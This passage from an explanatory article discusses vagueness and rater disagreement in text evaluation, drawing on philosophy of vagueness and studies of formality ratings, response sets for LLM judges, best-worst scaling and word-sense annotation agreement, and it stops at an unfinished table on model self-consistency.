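7. Hello, could you please send me the file?
8. Hello, could you please send me the document?
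9. Good morning, could you please send me the document?
10. Good morning, I would be grateful if you could send me the document.
11. Dear Ms. Ortiz, I would be grateful if you could send me the document.
12. Dear Ms. Ortiz, I would be grateful if you could send me the document at your earliest convenience.

Sentence 1 is not formal. If a sentence in this list is not formal, it seems safe to say that one more change of this size will not make it formal. Applying that step eleven times leads to the absurd conclusion that sentence 12 is not formal. This is a *sorites* argument, from the Greek for "heap". Ancient writers credited the original to Eubulides of Miletus, who asked how many grains make a heap.

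Two consistent judges can rank texts in exactly the same order and still give different yes-or-no answers, because they switch from no to yes at different points. Suppose twelve sentences are ordered from worst to best fit, and one judge first says yes at sentence 7 and the other at sentence 10. They disagree about sentences 7, 8 and 9, so they agree on 75 percent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa is 0.50, which is only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

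Linguists often model vague words like "strong" with a threshold, in which a person is strong if their strength exceeds some value θ that the word leaves open. In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) had people set θ with a slider. Participants read sentences about Jack, a player in an imaginary tug-of-war league where average strength is 50, and indicated how strong he would have to be. About 30 people rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the distribution of their thresholds as the interpretation of the word.

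They also varied the *comparison class*, the group against which a reader measures Jack. Beginners in the league average 30 and professionals 70, so "very strong for a beginner" has a different threshold from "very strong for a professional". Similarly, sentence 9 is formal for a text message but ordinary for a letter to a court, so two judges with different kinds of writing in mind may disagree even if they would use the same threshold for each kind. Stating the comparison class removes this source of disagreement, although "formal for a text message" is still vague.

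Lipkin and colleagues compared people's thresholds with those of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The thresholds were distributed similarly for sentences such as "Jack is strong". For "weak" and "not strong", the model tended to set the threshold higher than people did. Newer models may not share this fault, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge's verdicts on "is informal" are the reverse of its verdicts on "is formal".

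### Is one of the judges wrong?

Philosophers disagree about what happens in the middle of a sorites series, and their theories differ on whether two judges who disagree about sentence 7 have made a mistake.

Epistemicists hold that "formal" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Somewhere in the list a formal sentence directly follows one that is not formal, so the premise that small changes never matter is false. Timothy Williamson explains in *Vagueness* (1994) that nobody can find the boundary because it depends on how everyone uses the word, in ways too complicated to trace. Slightly different usage would have moved it, so a judge who correctly calls sentence 7 formal could easily have held the same belief and been wrong. The judge is right by luck, which is not enough for knowledge. On this view exactly one of the two judges is wrong, but neither has been careless and no expert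 can say which. Epistemicism has the advantage of keeping ordinary logic, but its critics find it hard to believe that the habits of millions of speakers set an exact boundary between "Hello, could you" and "Good morning, could you".

Supervaluationists, who usually start from Kit Fine's "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975), deny that usage fixes a single boundary for "formal". They hold that the word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, each with a different boundary. A sentence is formal if it counts as formal on all of them and not formal if it counts as formal on none. Sentence 7 counts as formal on some but not others, so "sentence 7 is formal" is neither true nor false. If the judges are claiming that the description is true or that it is false, both overstate their case. If they are only reporting where they have chosen to draw the line, neither is wrong.

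Some combinations of verdicts are still mistaken, even when each verdict would be permissible alone. A judge who calls sentence 7 formal and sentence 9 not formal has made an error, because no acceptable way of drawing the line gives both verdicts. The theory also has the awkward consequence that the list has a first formal sentence, because every way of making "formal" precise creates one, but it is not true of any particular sentence that it is the first.

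Degree theorists let truth vary between 0 and 1. Joseph Goguen developed this idea in the late 1960s from Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets. Suppose formality rises from 0 at sentence 1 to 1 at sentence 12 in equal steps of about 0.09. On a standard rule, "if P, then Q" falls short of full truth only by the amount that Q is less true than P. Each step of the sorites ("if this sentence is not formal, neither is the next") is then 0.91 true. The argument is persuasive because every premise is nearly true, but it fails because the small shortfalls add up over eleven steps to a completely false conclusion. Sentence 7 is formal to degree 0.55, so a judge who says yes is off by 0.45 and a judge who says no is off by 0.55.

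Critics ask what could make the degree 0.55 rather than 0.54. A degree of truth also differs from the share of judges who say yes. If every judge says yes to any text with a degree above 0.5, they all say yes to sentence 7, and the average verdict is 1. So the averages that Zhong and colleagues took over crowdworkers don't measure degrees of truth, even though they also lie between 0 and 1.

Stewart Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006) comes closest to defining a borderline text as one that competent judges could reasonably classify either way. In a series of sentences that gradually change in formality, Shapiro would let speakers call the middle ones formal or not without misusing the word, so disagreement about them is not an error. However, a speaker who has called sentence 7 formal should not then deny that sentence 8 is formal in the same conversation.

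None of these theories supports the usual practice of scoring verdicts on borderline texts against one answer key. Even epistemicists, who believe that a correct answer exists, deny that anyone could know it. Adding "borderline" as a third option is an improvement, but the boundaries of that category are also vague, a problem that philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Judges who agree that sentence 7 is borderline may disagree about sentence 5.

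### One dimension or several

The boundary of "old" is unclear, but everyone agrees that it concerns age. "Formal" is unclear in another way as well, because it concerns several things at once. Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, use this difference to classify words in VAGO, a program that looks for vague expressions in texts. It has four classes:

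| Class | Examples | What a reader may have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | "around", "nearly", "roughly" | How close is close enough |
| Generality | "some", "at least" | Nothing, since the conditions are precise |
| Degree vagueness | "tall", "old", "large" | Where to draw the line on one scale |
| Combinatorial vagueness | "beautiful", "intelligent", "good" | Which scales count, how much each counts, and where to draw the line |

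(Guélorget and colleagues count generality as a kind of vagueness, but they also note that "some students" simply means more than zero students.)

Guélorget and colleagues treat the first two classes as factual and the last two as subjective. Two competent speakers can know the same facts about a man's height and still disagree about whether he is tall. The researchers expect more disagreement when a word involves more dimensions, especially if it has no standard scale, as with "smart". They take this from earlier work in linguistics and do not test it. One reason to expect it is that judges of "tall" can differ only in where they put the threshold, whereas judges of "smart" can also differ in how they weigh memory against wit.

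If they are right, most evaluative words are of the more troublesome kind. Of the 1,527 English terms in the version of VAGO they used, 1,470 were combinatorial and only 35 were vague in degree. These figures count dictionary entries, mostly adjectives, rather than how often people use the words. But the predicates evaluators care about, such as "helpful", "biased" and "toxic", also combine several considerations.

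### Comparing two texts

Comparing two texts seems to avoid the sorites paradox. A judge can see that sentence 10 is more formal than sentence 4 without knowing where formality begins, just as they can see which of two people is taller without defining "tall". Because a comparison needs no cut-off, judges who rank the texts the same way will agree even if their thresholds differ.

It does not settle how to combine the dimensions. Recall the two refusals, "I'm afraid we can't approve your request this time" (A) and "Pls note that we hereby decline yr request" (B). Suppose all judges agree on these scores out of 10:

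| | Vocabulary | Grammar and spelling | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 3 |

If vocabulary gets a share *w* of the weight and the other two features split the rest evenly, then

score of A = 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

score of B = 8w + 2.5(1 − w) = 2.5 + 5.5w

The two texts score equally when *w* is about 0.58. A judge who gives vocabulary half the weight scores A at 6.0 and B at 5.25, and picks A. A judge who gives it 70 percent of the weight scores A at 5.2 and B at 6.35, and picks B. Both judges noticed the same features and did the arithmetic correctly. A supervaluationist would say that A is more formal than B only if A scores higher under every acceptable weighting, which it probably does not.

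The choice of pairs therefore strongly affects how often judges agree. In the list of twelve requests, each sentence is more formal than the one before it in some respect and no less formal in the others, so it hardly matters how judges weight those respects, and they should nearly always agree. They will agree much less about pairs like the two refusals, in which each text is more formal in some respect. An agreement rate for "more formal" is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how many pairs involved such a conflict.

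Even a single judge's comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose a judge compares texts on vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and calls one text more formal than another if it is ahead on at least two of the three. From most to least formal, three texts rank X, Z, Y for vocabulary; Y, X, Z for grammar; and Z, Y, X for politeness. The judge then calls Y more formal than X, Z more formal than Y, and X more formal than Z. No scale of formality can reproduce these verdicts, although the judge has applied one sensible rule consistently. This is the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet found in majority voting in the eighteenth century, with features in place of voters. A judge who instead adds up weighted scores for the features avoids it.

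Offering "neither" as an answer helps, but evaluators should define it. Suppose a judge can't decide whether A or B is more formal, and someone changes "I'm afraid we can't" in A to "I am afraid we cannot". The new version is more formal than A, so if A and B were exactly equal, it would also be more formal than B. A judge who still can't decide between the new version and B did not regard A and B as equal. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used this kind of argument about values that are hard to compare, such as the merits of two careers. For formality, it suggests that "no clear difference" is a better label for the third option than "equally formal".

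### How much implication counts as a mention

"Mentions risk" contains no adjective that a lexicon like VAGO would be likely to flag, but it is both ambiguous and vague. The two readers of the company's annual report disagreed about whether a text can mention something that it only implies, which is a disagreement between two readings. If "mentions" requires a word such as "risk" or "danger", the boundary is fairly sharp. If an implied danger is enough, another sorites series begins:

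1. We may lose our largest customer, which is a serious risk.
2. If our largest customer left, we would have to close a factory.
3. The contract with our largest customer ends in March, and we expect to renew it.
4. The contract with our largest customer runs for six more years.
5. We have one very large customer.
6. We have customers in nine countries.

The broad reading clearly covers sentences 1 and 2. Sentence 6 is hardly about risk, though an investor might connect it to exchange rates. For sentences 3 to 5, the judgment depends on how likely the loss is, how much damage it would do, and how much the reader has to infer. Because these factors can vary separately, judges who agree that implied risks count can still disagree about whether a sentence fits.

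An evaluator could get near-perfect agreement by insisting on the narrow reading, but the judgments would be less valid, just as they are when judges only look for the word "risk".

### When both answers seem reasonable

Most evaluations use *forced choice*, where the judge has to pick one answer even if several seem reasonable. A *response set* is the full list of answers the judge would accept. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both.

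In 2024, Guerdan and colleagues proposed counting a model's answer as correct if it matches any reasonable reading of the question, so either answer about the Cheesehead would be correct. In a simulation, the usual method of scoring against one answer per item made models look worse than they were, and the gap grew as more items had several correct answers. Suppose a model matches the answer key on 80 of 100 texts, and 12 of its 20 misses are on texts where both answers are reasonable. Under the proposed rule, its score rises from 80 to 92. If the evaluator knows that both answers are reasonable for 30 of the 100 texts, but not which 30, the true score could be anywhere from 80 to 100.

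The weakness of this rule is that it gives credit for either answer when a text is borderline. Random guessing would score 100 percent on a collection made up entirely of such texts.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, instead keep track of how many people accept each answer. Their model follows a verdict through several stages. Each person starts with a *stable response set*, the answers that this person would consistently accept if they did the task carefully. Inattention may then change it, for instance when somebody overlooks one of two reasonable answers. Finally, the question format makes the person choose a single answer from whatever set remains. For one text, the decomposition theorem connects these stages in a single equation:

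O = F(Eθ*)

θ* lists the share of people with each stable response set. E is a table of probabilities that turns these into the response sets that people would report, errors included. F is another such table, which gives the chance that a person with a certain response set will pick each answer. O is the result, the share of people who answer yes and the share who answer no. The proof adds up, over all response sets, the probability of holding the set, reporting it and picking the answer from it.

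Suppose that 40 percent of people accept only "yes" for the company paragraph, 60 percent accept both "yes" and "no", and nobody makes errors. If people in the second group choose evenly between the two answers, half of them say "yes". Now suppose that another population of judges, such as one model asked many times, has the same response sets but answers "no" whenever it accepts both answers.

| Answers accepted | Share | Say yes, if people split evenly | Say yes, if judges resolve doubt to no |
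|---|---|---|---|
| Only yes | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The majority verdict is yes among the people and no among the judges. Comparing these verdicts would show a disagreement, even though the two populations have identical opinions. Ordinary carelessness would have a much smaller effect in this example. If one in ten of the people who accept both answers overlooked yes and reported only no, the people's yes rate would fall from 70 to 67 percent.

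Conversely, another population of judges might have no doubts, with 70 percent accepting only yes and 30 percent accepting only no. Their forced choices would match the people's exactly, but their opinions would be quite different. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task is *fully specified*, meaning that every response set contains just one answer. This is because a yes-or-no question yields one number, the yes rate, while the shares of the three response sets include two unknowns, even though they must add up to 100 percent.

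They therefore recommend asking for response sets and comparing the shares of people and judges who accept each answer. In the example, all the people accept yes and 60 percent accept no, which gives the pair (1.0, 0.6). The judges who resolve doubts to no have the same pair, so the sum of the squared differences is 0, and this measure correctly shows no disagreement. The judges without doubts have the pair (0.7, 0.3), so the sum is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18.

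To turn the pair back into a decision, the evaluator sets a threshold τ, for instance by treating a comment as toxic if at least 30 percent of people would accept that label. This draws a sharp line through a vague predicate, much as a supervaluationist's precise versions of the predicate do. But the evaluator chooses the line openly, based on the consequences of the decision, instead of leaving it to the habits of whoever happened to answer.

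### What the experiments found

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. Each model answered in both formats, with ten samples per item. For each measure of agreement with people, the researchers then asked which model an evaluator would select, and how well that model would decide which outputs to block and estimate how many outputs have a certain property.

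In the worst case, selecting judges by forced-choice agreement led to a judge that performed 31 percent worse than the one selected by response sets. The notes to the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, by the paper's first author, Luke Guerdan, give an example in which OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but the standard method ranked it fourth. The models also differed in how they resolved doubts, and this difference makes forced choices misleading. If every judge and every person resolved doubts in the same way, much of the problem would disappear.

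The human side of the experiments is partly hypothetical. The existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices, not which other answers they would have accepted. The researchers reconstructed the missing response sets with a single number β, the share of people who would also have accepted the positive answer (such as "toxic") among those who gave the negative one. They tried several values of β from the range they had measured in the models. The experiments therefore show that forced choice can select the wrong judge if people who give the negative answer would also accept the positive one about as often as models do.

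Guerdan and colleagues also scored the two practical jobs against response sets, which gave the winning method, itself based on response sets, an advantage over measures based on forced choices. This scoring is reasonable for a filter meant to catch everything that a fair number of people could call toxic. It is harder to justify for predicting how users will vote when a website offers them only two buttons, because those votes are forced choices.

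### Assumptions of the model

The theorem assumes that everyone who reports the same response set for a text has the same chance of picking each answer from it. This is unlikely to be true of real people. A professional moderator may resolve doubts towards "toxic" and a casual reader towards "not toxic". For one text and one group, the difference does little harm, because F can contain the group's average. It can cause errors when an evaluator estimates F on one set of texts and uses it on another. Suppose that half of a group are moderators who always resolve doubts to yes, that the rest always resolve them to no, and that F therefore contains an even split. On a new text, 60 percent of the group accept only yes and 40 percent accept both answers, and everyone in that 40 percent is a moderator. The model predicts a yes rate of 80 percent, but the true rate is 100 percent because all the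 people in doubt answer yes.

The experiments also use the same β for every item in a task, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. In the earlier example, 40 percent of people accept only yes for a paragraph and 60 percent accept either answer. If that 60 percent splits evenly, 30 percent of people answer no, and all of them would also have accepted yes, so β is 100 percent. If 40 percent instead accept only no for a text and the other 60 percent still split evenly, 70 percent answer no. Only 30 of those 70 would also have accepted yes, so β is 43 percent, even though people resolve their doubts in the same way. Using a single β per task will therefore give wrong results for some texts even if people behave exactly as the rest of the model assumes.

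The response sets can also contain errors. lguerdan argues that even hasty answers are good enough to choose between judges, since people's errors don't change how the judges rank. That is plausible if the errors are random and cancel out, but a bias in one direction can reverse a close ranking. Suppose 50 percent of people would accept yes for a text if they answered carefully, while judge A accepts yes in 45 percent of its answers and judge B in 58 percent. Judge A is closer, but if careless raters tick yes too often and the measured figure is 56 percent, judge B appears closer.

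Careless answers are also difficult to tell from considered ones. A person may accept both answers because either is a fair use of the word, because they suspect that one is correct but can't tell which, or because ticking both boxes is quick. All three reasons produce the same response set, although an epistemicist would want to separate the first two and any evaluator would want to exclude the third.

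Guerdan and colleagues recommend avoiding these difficulties where possible by specifying the task fully, for example with a clearly defined "maybe" for single texts or a "tie" for pairs. Raters can then choose "both" as a separate answer, so the share choosing each option directly shows the response sets. This works less well when descriptions are vague, because people can also disagree about where "maybe" begins. For evaluators who already have many forced-choice ratings, lguerdan suggests collecting about 100 ratings in both formats to estimate the missing response sets.

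If even that is impossible, lguerdan recommends comparing the full distributions of forced choices using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. This keeps more information than a majority vote, but it cannot recover the doubts that forced choice hides. In the worked example, it would give a perfect score to the judges who have no doubts and a worse one to the judges who share the people's opinions exactly.

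## How far people agree with one another

Most people have some sense of what makes writing formal, so formality is a convenient test of whether they agree without instructions. In *Informality Judgment at Sentence Level and Experiments with Formality Score*, Lahiri, Mitra and Lu (2011) asked four undergraduates to label sentences as formal or informal and gave them no definition. Two students agreed on 69 percent of 2,120 sentences from popular blogs, and the other two agreed on 76 percent of 3,010 sentences from news articles. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.164 for the blogs and 0.019 for the news.

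The two students who read the news sentences agreed on which were informal barely more often than chance. One chose 454 sentences and the other 423, with 71 in common, and two people choosing that many at random would have about 64 in common. The two blog readers agreed slightly more, but one called 340 sentences informal and the other 648, so an estimate of how informal blogs are would nearly double if it relied on the second reader instead of the first.

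### Ratings on a scale

Lahiri and Lu (2011), in *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality*, used a scale from 1 (very informal) to 5 (very formal), again with no definition. Two undergraduates first rated 100 sentences as a pilot, working independently in the same room. They then rated 500 more on their own, a quarter each from blogs, online forums, news and academic papers. Cohen's kappa was 0.229 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.580, excluding 25 sentences that at least one of them had marked "not sure". Kappa is lower because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, whereas alpha can penalize small differences less. The ratings were two or more points apart for only 40 sentences, many of them very long, very short or ungrammatical.

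Lahiri and Lu conclude that people agree better on a scale than with two labels, but their evidence for this is weak. On blog sentences, kappa was 0.172 with the scale and 0.164 with two labels. It rose more for news, from 0.019 to 0.161, but each figure comes from a single pair of students. The overall kappa of 0.229 is higher than the kappa for any of the four sources, because a mixed collection contains easy contrasts between academic papers and forum posts. On the academic sentences alone, alpha was 0.077. Lahiri and Lu also take a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two sets of ratings as a sign that the students ranked the sentences alike. It was 0.97 for the academic sentences, on which they barely agreed, so it can't be good evidence of that. (Any two lists of numbers from 1 to 5 tend to have a high cosine similarity.)

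More recent figures come from research on formality transfer, the rewriting of informal sentences as formal ones or the reverse. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) gave eight highly proficient English speakers detailed guidelines with examples and had two of them score each of 640 rewrites from 0 to 100. The correlation between the two people's scores was 0.86 for whether the rewrite kept the original content, 0.66 for fluency, and 0.52 for whether it fitted the intended style. The same people scored the same texts on all three, so general carelessness can't explain why they agreed least on style.

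The size of that gap may depend on the texts. In Zhang, Ge and Sun (2020), *Parallel Data Augmentation for Formality Style Transfer*, two linguistics graduates scored how much more formal each rewrite was than its source, from 0 to 2, and their scores correlated at 0.62. Their scores for preservation of meaning correlated at 0.61, far below the 0.86 that Lai and colleagues found for content. All the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested kept the meaning well, with average scores between 1.80 and 1.92, so the graduates had few differences to agree on, whereas Lai and colleagues included some much worse systems.

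### Why averages look more reliable than people

Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, averaged five crowdworkers' ratings of each sentence on a scale from −3 to 3. They report the intraclass correlation (ICC) of these averages, shown in the third column below. The last column is an estimate of the ICC for one rater, calculated from the third.

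| Source of sentences | Standard deviation of average scores | ICC, average of five raters | ICC, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Yahoo Answers | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Blogs | 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| News | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The calculation uses the Spearman-Brown formula, which treats each rating as the sum of two parts. One part is common to all raters and varies from sentence to sentence with variance T. The other is peculiar to the rater and the occasion, and has variance E. The reliability of one rating is then

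r = T / (T + E)

Averaging *k* independent ratings leaves T alone but divides E by *k*, because the peculiarities partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore

T / (T + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* at 0.49 and five raters, this gives 0.83. A researcher can reach almost any figure by hiring enough raters. About 31 raters per sentence would raise the figure for the news to 0.80, although any two of them would agree no better than before. The high figure indicates whether another group of the same size would arrive at similar averages.

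The table can also help explain why the ICC was only 0.39 for news but 0.83 for email. Most of the gap comes from the texts, because the news sentences differed much less in formality. The noise in an average of five ratings has a variance of (1 − ICC) times the variance of the average scores. For email that is 0.17 × 1.4², or 0.33. The variance for one rater is five times that, about 1.7, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The same steps give 1.5 points for news, so people rating news were only slightly noisier. With the noise removed, the standard deviation of the sentences' formality was about 0.5 points for news and 1.3 for email.

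The blog and news sentences came from SQUINKY, a corpus of 7,032 sentences that Lahiri (2015) describes in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*. Lahiri had the sentences rated twice, each time by five crowdworkers per sentence, with stricter entry requirements in the second round. The two sets of average formality ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 overall and 0.35 within the news sentences. If the Spearman-Brown formula holds here, two individuals' ratings would correlate at only about 0.30 overall.

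Lahiri also asked how much each sentence implies or leaves open to interpretation, and the two sets of averages for that question correlated at just 0.14. This suggests that people may also disagree about descriptions such as "mentions risk", which depend on how much a reader is willing to infer. However, Lahiri's question was more abstract than such descriptions, and it combined two things, since a sentence can strongly imply something without being open to interpretation.

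Averages can also hide the kind of disagreement among raters. Pavlick and Tetreault's raters gave "You should try herbal peppermint tea" formality scores of −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0. Another sentence, which addresses a governor politely but ends by telling somebody to go to hell, received −3, −2, −1, 0 and 3, for an average of −0.6. The raters mostly agreed that the first sentence was neutral, but the second mixes formal and informal elements, and they differed over which mattered more. Pavlick and Tetreault acknowledge that the average does not distinguish between these two cases.

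In one study, people rewrote informal sentences to make them more formal. Of 100 rewrites examined, half changed the capitalization, 39 percent the punctuation and 33 percent the wording. Some spelled out contractions, added background or made the sentence more polite. People evidently treat formality as a combination of features.

### Rating one text or comparing several

A person who rates texts one at a time has to decide what each point on the scale means and apply that meaning consistently. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on rating the intensity of emotions, notes that people may reinterpret part of the scale after seeing more examples. Asking people to compare texts with one another instead avoids this problem.

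In *best-worst scaling*, the judge sees several texts, usually four, and picks the one that fits the description best and the one that fits it worst. If A is the most formal of four texts and D the least, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) points out, two choices thus settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. The score of a text is

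(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

If a sentence appears in eight sets, and is the most formal in five and the least formal in one, it scores (5 − 1) / 8, or 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both best-worst scaling and a rating scale to measure how positive or negative the same words and phrases are. They randomly split each method's answers in half, calculated scores from each half, and checked how well the two rankings matched. The average rank correlation over 100 splits was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The advantage of best-worst scaling was clearest for phrases, which are more complex than single words.

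The two methods used the same number of answers, over 64,000 each, but people read four items for each best-worst answer and only one for each rating. Each item was therefore read four times as often under best-worst scaling, which may explain part of its advantage. Both correlations also describe averages over many answers, so they don't measure how often two people would make the same choice. Positive or negative feeling is also arguably a simpler quality than formality. It can be unclear which of two texts is more formal when one has more formal vocabulary and the other has better grammar.

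Another limitation of best-worst scores is that they place a text relative to the others in its collection, so a score of 0.5 means something quite different among text messages than among legal letters. An auditor can use the scores directly to compare how formally two chatbots write, but someone deciding whether a letter is formal enough to send still has to choose a cut-off.

### People who change their own verdicts

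Some of the disagreement between two people would occur even if one person judged the same items twice. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether 540 items belonged to certain categories, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and asked them again in a second session. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers about clear cases, such as whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture. They disagreed with each other about borderline cases, such as bookends, and often reversed their own answers.

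McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. Their results are consistent with each student saying yes to anything similar enough to a typical member, with the required similarity shifting a little from day to day. Chairs and cucumbers are too far from the boundary for such a shift to matter. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed the 1978 data and found that the chance of a yes mostly followed how typical an item was, changing steeply around a threshold. There were also systematic exceptions, and further data linked some of them to unfamiliar items. That weakens the original conclusion somewhat, because a student who doesn't know what an object is may waver over it even if the category has a clear boundary.

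These were single words, and people may behave differently with whole texts. If they behave similarly, a researcher should have some people judge borderline texts twice before blaming low agreement on differences between people. For example, if people repeat their own verdicts on only 75 percent of borderline texts and agree with each other on 70 percent, differences of opinion explain very little of the disagreement, because independent judges can't agree with each other more often than with themselves.

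### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

If people disagreed only because they wavered or were careless, their judgments would cluster around a single answer as more were collected. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A reader makes a similar judgment when deciding whether saying that a contract ends in March counts as mentioning risk.

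Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. The workers assumed that the first sentence was true and rated the second on a slider from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). The researchers removed workers whose answers rarely matched anyone else's or who had given too few answers. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, so that a habit of using only the middle of the slider would not count as disagreement. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

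For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape expected from random error around one true answer. The other could combine several bell curves if that fitted better. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings set aside. For most pairs the two did equally well. Where they differed, the combination of curves nearly always predicted better, so the extra peaks were not accidents of the ratings used for fitting. The researchers report that disagreements also persisted when they varied how much context people saw.

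The test counts only a narrow range of patterns as error. If most people push the slider to its end at 50 while a few stop at various points short of it, the ratings will be lopsided, and two curves may describe them better than one even though there are not two groups with different opinions. The result therefore establishes that the pattern of disagreement is repeatable, but falls slightly short of showing that people hold distinct opinions.

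People can disagree in a repeatable way even when their average rating is very reliable. Suppose 25 people put the slider at 40 for a certain pair and 15 leave it at 0. The average is 25, and another large group would produce nearly the same average, but nobody in either group would rate the pair near 25.

### Finer and coarser categories

People also disagree when a scheme requires distinctions they don't normally make. *Word sense disambiguation* is the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. In Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, three professional lexicographers independently chose senses for 363 words in context. The senses came from WordNet, a database that divides meanings very finely. For example, it has separate senses of "say" for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring it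 as an opinion. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for 35.5 percent of the words.

Philippov and colleagues then merged related senses according to a fixed table and rescored the same answers. Unanimous agreement rose to 63.1 percent. On all 363 items, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.537 to 0.740. On the 307 items where at least two experts had originally agreed, the average kappa between pairs of experts rose by almost the same amount, from 0.600 to 0.805. Both of these averages are inflated because the selection excludes the items with the worst disagreements.

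Some gain was inevitable because merging categories can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Philippov and colleagues estimated this gain by merging senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size. Random merging raised Fleiss' kappa by 0.093 on average, compared with 0.203 for the real table. A little under half of the improvement can therefore be expected from random merging, and the rest came from merging the senses that experts actually confuse. The table was the company's own. Three public tables also raised kappa, to between 0.575 and 0.683, so the size of the gain depends on the table.

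The researchers chose these items because versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing labels. The items were therefore unusually hard, and the figures don't describe ordinary text, but they do show that expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Merging categories also loses information. An evaluator could raise agreement on "mentions risk" by no longer distinguishing stated risks from implied ones, but then couldn't tell whether companies had become more candid.

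The number of categories probably matters less than how many texts fall close to a boundary between them. Merging the senses of "say" removes the boundary, but reducing formality to two labels leaves one in the middle of the scale, where many sentences lie. This would explain why two labels did no better than five in the formality studies.

In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, a meta-analysis of many published projects, Bayerl and Paul (2011) link agreement to the number of categories, the training of the annotators, the purpose of the annotation and the way researchers calculate percentage agreement. Comparisons between studies need caution because the calculation method can change the reported figure even when people's answers are the same. The meta-analysis also can't fully separate the factors, since projects with long training may differ from others in many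 ways. Training can also raise agreement merely by teaching everyone the same arbitrary habit.

### Error or information

Researchers have traditionally settled disagreement by majority vote or an expert's decision. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticized this practice in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), calling the idea of a single correct answer a myth and arguing that disagreement shows which texts are unclear and which categories work badly. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank used the more neutral term "human label variation" and argued for taking it into account when collecting data, training models and evaluating them.

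Suppose ten people read a paragraph, and six say it mentions risk while four say it doesn't. Someone who thinks the four are mistaken would record a yes, perhaps after an expert had checked it, and mark any judge that answers no as wrong. Someone who thinks the disagreement is useful information would record 60 percent instead. A judge that estimates 60 percent would get full marks, and one that is certain of a yes would lose some for overconfidence.

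The word-sense study contains examples of both labeling errors and reasonable disagreement. In the phrase "for the past week", the old answer key gave "week" the sense of seven days starting on a Sunday. All three lexicographers independently chose the ordinary sense of any seven days. The old label was an error, so there was no reason to preserve it as a legitimate point of view. In another sentence, about whether there was "evidence" that passion had influenced a jury, two experts chose the everyday sense, and the third chose the legal sense because the passage concerned a court ruling. Both choices are reasonable, but a majority vote discards the legal one.

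Philippov and colleagues took the first approach. They kept any sense that two of the three experts had chosen, which changed 211 labels, and removed 56 items, including 29 on which each expert had chosen a different sense. They argue that a benchmark that ranks models a fraction of a point apart needs one defensible answer per item. But those 29 items may be the ones that best show where the categories fail, and a model's score on the remaining items doesn't measure how it handles such cases.

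Keeping the whole distribution also has practical problems. Ten readers are too few to measure it well. A six-to-four split is compatible with anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent of the wider population saying yes, so a judge could lose marks for failing to match random variation in the sample. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 50 raters per item narrow the range but cost five times as much. The distribution also includes mistakes as well as differences of opinion, so even Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed some workers before looking for persistent disagreement.

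Asking the same people again doesn't cleanly separate slips from considered judgments, because McCloskey and Glucksberg's students also reversed their answers on borderline items they had presumably thought about. It helps more to ask people for their reasons, as the lexicographers could do in written notes, and to see whether a new group splits the same way. Whichever side a researcher takes, it makes sense to publish every individual verdict, as Philippov and colleagues did, because nobody can recover them from the majority verdict alone.

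## Asking the same model again or in different words

Testing whether people repeat their verdicts is slow, because they have to come back after they have had time to forget their first answers. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so anyone can test its self-consistency in minutes. Four changes to a question should leave the verdict as it was:

| Change | Question put to the model |
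|---|---|
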